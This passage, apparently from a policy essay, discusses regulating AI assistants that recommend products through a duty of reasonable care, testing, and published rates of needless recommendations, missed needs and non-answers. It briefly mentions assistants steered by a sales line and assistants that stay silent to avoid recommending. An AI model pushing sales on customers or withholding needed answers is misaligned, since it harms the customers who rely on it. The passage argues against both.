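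A duty to take reasonable care, backed by testing, carries less of this risk. An operator that published its rates of needless recommendations, missed needs and non-answers, and corrected faults promptly, would have a good defence when an individual answer turned out badly. An operator that had never tested its assistant, or had kept a sales line after seeing its effects, would have to show that its customers would have bought anyway. Regulators would need to limit all three rates, because a limit on needless recommendations alone would reward operators whose assistants stayed silent.
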